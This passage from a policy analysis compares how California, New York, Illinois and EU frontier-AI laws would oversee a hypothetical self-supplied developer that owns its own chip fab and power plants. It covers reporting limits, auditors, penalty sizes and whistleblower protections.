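| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
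| Dates | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Registration from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens someone's life. The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

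New York is still building its enforcement staff. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

### One self-supplied developer under all four

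A hypothetical developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and owns a fab, data centres and gas power plants, all in Texas. It sells access to its models in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. This year it trained a new model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, using chips equivalent to 200,000 H100s for 86 days.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Nothing | Headquarters and New York offices | Headquarters and Illinois offices | Nothing routine |
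| Chips | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, though an auditor might see records | Chip time spent on training, on request, if the developer follows the code |
| Energy | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Energy used for training, on request |
| Training runs | That a released model took more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Early notice of the run, and its number of operations on request |

Every entry in this table relies on information the developer reports. None of the three states would learn that the fab exists unless the developer chose to mention it. The EU separately requires large data centres on its territory to report their energy use, but this developer has none there.

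The EU could check whether the developer's figures for operations, chip time and energy are consistent, but this would not catch a developer that halved all three. At 34% of its theoretical speed, an H100 would need about 413 million hours to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 1 kilowatt per chip, plus a quarter more for cooling and losses, training would use about 516 gigawatt-hours. If the developer halved only the energy figure, the Commission would have good reason to ask why. If it halved all three, a utility's bill could reveal the true energy use, but this developer generates its own power and has no utility. The EU rules also let a developer that does not know its energy use estimate it from its computing resources, and an estimate made this way cannot be used to check the computing figures.

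If the developer's fab kept 24,000 working chips a month off its books, as in the earlier example, that alone would not break any of the four laws, because none of them requires a developer to declare its chips. The developer would break the state laws if it used the hidden chips to train a model above 10²⁶ operations without applying its safety framework, but the state would have to discover the model before it could act. The EU law generally applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so it probably would not cover a model that the developer kept for its own use in Texas.

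By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model or company is covered. That would be hard with a threshold based on computing operations, because someone would have to measure them.

### Rights to enter, read meters and demand records

None of the three state laws lets officials enter a data centre, read an electricity meter or demand a fab's production records. State attorneys general can generally subpoena records, which could include production logs, but only when they are investigating a suspected violation.

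New York and Illinois could ask for more without passing a new law. In both states, the registration statement must contain "all the information required by" the office or agency that receives it. New York's office may also consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could plausibly use these powers to require a list of data centres, chip numbers and yearly electricity use. A developer might argue in court that the legislature meant only the contact and ownership details that the law lists. Even if the state won, the penalty for false information in the statement would be only $1,000 a day.

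The European Commission has stronger powers. It can demand documents, test a model through technical access that may include the source code, and restrict the model or remove it from the market. EU product rules also let officials enter business premises, and the AI Office can use this power when it checks an AI product that a company has built on its own model, though it could not do so at a site in Texas. The power to remove a model from the market still gives the EU influence over a foreign developer that wants European customers, without involving any of the developer's suppliers.

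Several federal proposals would also oversee developers directly. The Great American AI Act would combine audits with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. In July, its sponsors' proposals on audits and transparency reports became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

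These reports describe oversight of models, not of fabs or power plants. An auditor's access to production logs or meter readings would depend on how broadly Congress defined the records a developer must hand over. If Congress froze state laws in 2027, it could halt the Illinois audits before they began.

### The argument from legal compulsion

A government arguably needs supplier chokepoints only for companies outside its jurisdiction. A developer within its jurisdiction has buildings, staff and bank accounts there, and can't move a fab overseas to avoid a subpoena. Lawmakers can require the developer to report its chips and energy, make false reports a crime and send inspectors to check.

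American nuclear power shows that regulators can oversee an operator directly, without relying on its suppliers for information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating commercial nuclear plant, and the owners must give them office space and immediate access. Congress could give inspectors similar rights at large data centres and chip factories. It has already required private companies to accept inspections under treaties.

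This is a good argument about what governments could do, but the four existing laws do far less, and three difficulties would remain even under a stronger law.

A subpoena gets the government a company's records but doesn't ensure that they are accurate. The threat of punishment helps only if the company thinks it might be caught, and suppliers' invoices were one of the most likely ways to catch it. Penalties must also be large enough to matter. At the $500,000 for 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues assumed, 24,000 hidden chips would be worth $750 million. A $1 million fine would barely affect the decision to hide them, even if the company were certain to be caught. SpaceX spent $1 million on AI infrastructure about every eight minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The EU's 3% fine would come to $600 million for the imagined developer, but if the chance of detection were one in ten, the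 expected fine would be only $60 million.

The second difficulty is political. California's earlier proposals included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, but the final law has neither, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed an amended version in March 2026 that cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The White House has tried to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes.

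These changes had many causes, and Illinois passed its audit requirement despite them. But a developer that owns a fab and power plants has more to bargain with than one that only writes software. SpaceX won tax relief in Texas after saying it might build elsewhere, and the Justice Department sided with xAI over its turbines. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its reporting duties, so an outside group could not sue as the NAACP did in Mississippi.

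The third difficulty is secrecy. All three states let developers black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer decides what to black out, but must give a reason and keep the original for five years. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, so journalists couldn't use them as they used local records on Terafab. California's law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, which could matter a great deal for a defence contractor.

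Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange developers' confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Comparing the reports would expose a developer that gave New York and Illinois different accounts, but not one that gave both the same false account.

### Auditors in place of suppliers

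Supporters of legal requirements can reply that an auditor could provide the evidence that used to come from suppliers. An auditor inside the company can see far more than a chip seller, including which jobs ran on which machines. The Illinois law is the best test of this argument because it specifies what the auditor may see and who learns the results.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its safety framework and met its publication duties, and is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for this. The auditor could reasonably ask for a log of all large training runs to confirm that the framework covered every model above 10²⁶ operations. A request for the fab's production records would be harder to justify, and the developer could object that its framework has nothing to do with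 chip yields.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason not to be too demanding. The developer can make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. It also removes its secrets from the report before the state receives it. Qualified auditors are in short supply too. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* pointed out that the 2028 start gave the field about a year and a half to build the expertise.

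Financial auditing has dealt with a similar problem. In 1938, the American drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have invented about $10 million of inventory, which its auditors had never inspected. The profession then made it standard practice for auditors to watch inventory being counted and to ask customers directly what they owed. A chip auditor could likewise count chips in the fab and the data centres. Outside confirmation would be harder to get, because a developer that supplies itself deals with few outsiders who keep their own records.

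An audit could replace much of the evidence that outside suppliers would otherwise provide, but only if the law required auditors to count chips and read meters themselves. It would also help if the state chose the auditors. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, and the states could pay for auditors the same way.

### Employees as witnesses

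A TSMC employee who reported a suspicious order would be exposing a customer, whereas a technician in a developer's own fab would be exposing their employer. But a developer that runs its own fab has to employ many more people, who could each report what they see. SpaceX, for example, has promised Grimes County 1,800 jobs at Terafab.

Suppose 200 employees knew that the fab was hiding chips, and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only ten people knew, the chance would be under 10%. In practice, employees' decisions are not independent, because they share the same fears and watch what happens to the first person who speaks, and legal protection matters partly because it affects all of them at once.

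The AI laws protect very few workers at chip factories and power plants. California and Illinois forbid retaliation against "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition covers safety researchers but not people who package chips or run turbines. The fab may also belong to a separate subsidiary, as Terafab does, in which case its workers might not count as the developer's employees. New York's amended act has no section on whistleblowers.

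Other workers have to rely on general laws. California and Illinois preserve their existing protections for employees who report violations, and New York's labour law covers some contractors as well as employees. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader and covers people who work for contractors and suppliers. But the imagined fab is in Texas, which gives private employees little protection for reporting wrongdoing. Federal law protects staff of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. That would help only if the hidden chips made the company's accounts misleading.

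Extending these protections to every fab and power plant worker would still leave a gap. They mostly cover reports of dangers to the public or violations of the law, and a developer that leaves chips undeclared violates no law if none requires it to declare them. If a state did require declarations, a technician who found 24,000 unrecorded chips would have a violation to report.

A whistleblower law should protect contractors and the staff of affiliates as well as the developer's own employees, and let them report directly to the regulator. It would work best alongside chip counts at several stages of production. To hide chips from a single count, a developer might need to involve only a few people at the test machines. To hide them from counts at cutting, packaging and installation too, it would have to involve staff at each of those stages, any of whom could report it.
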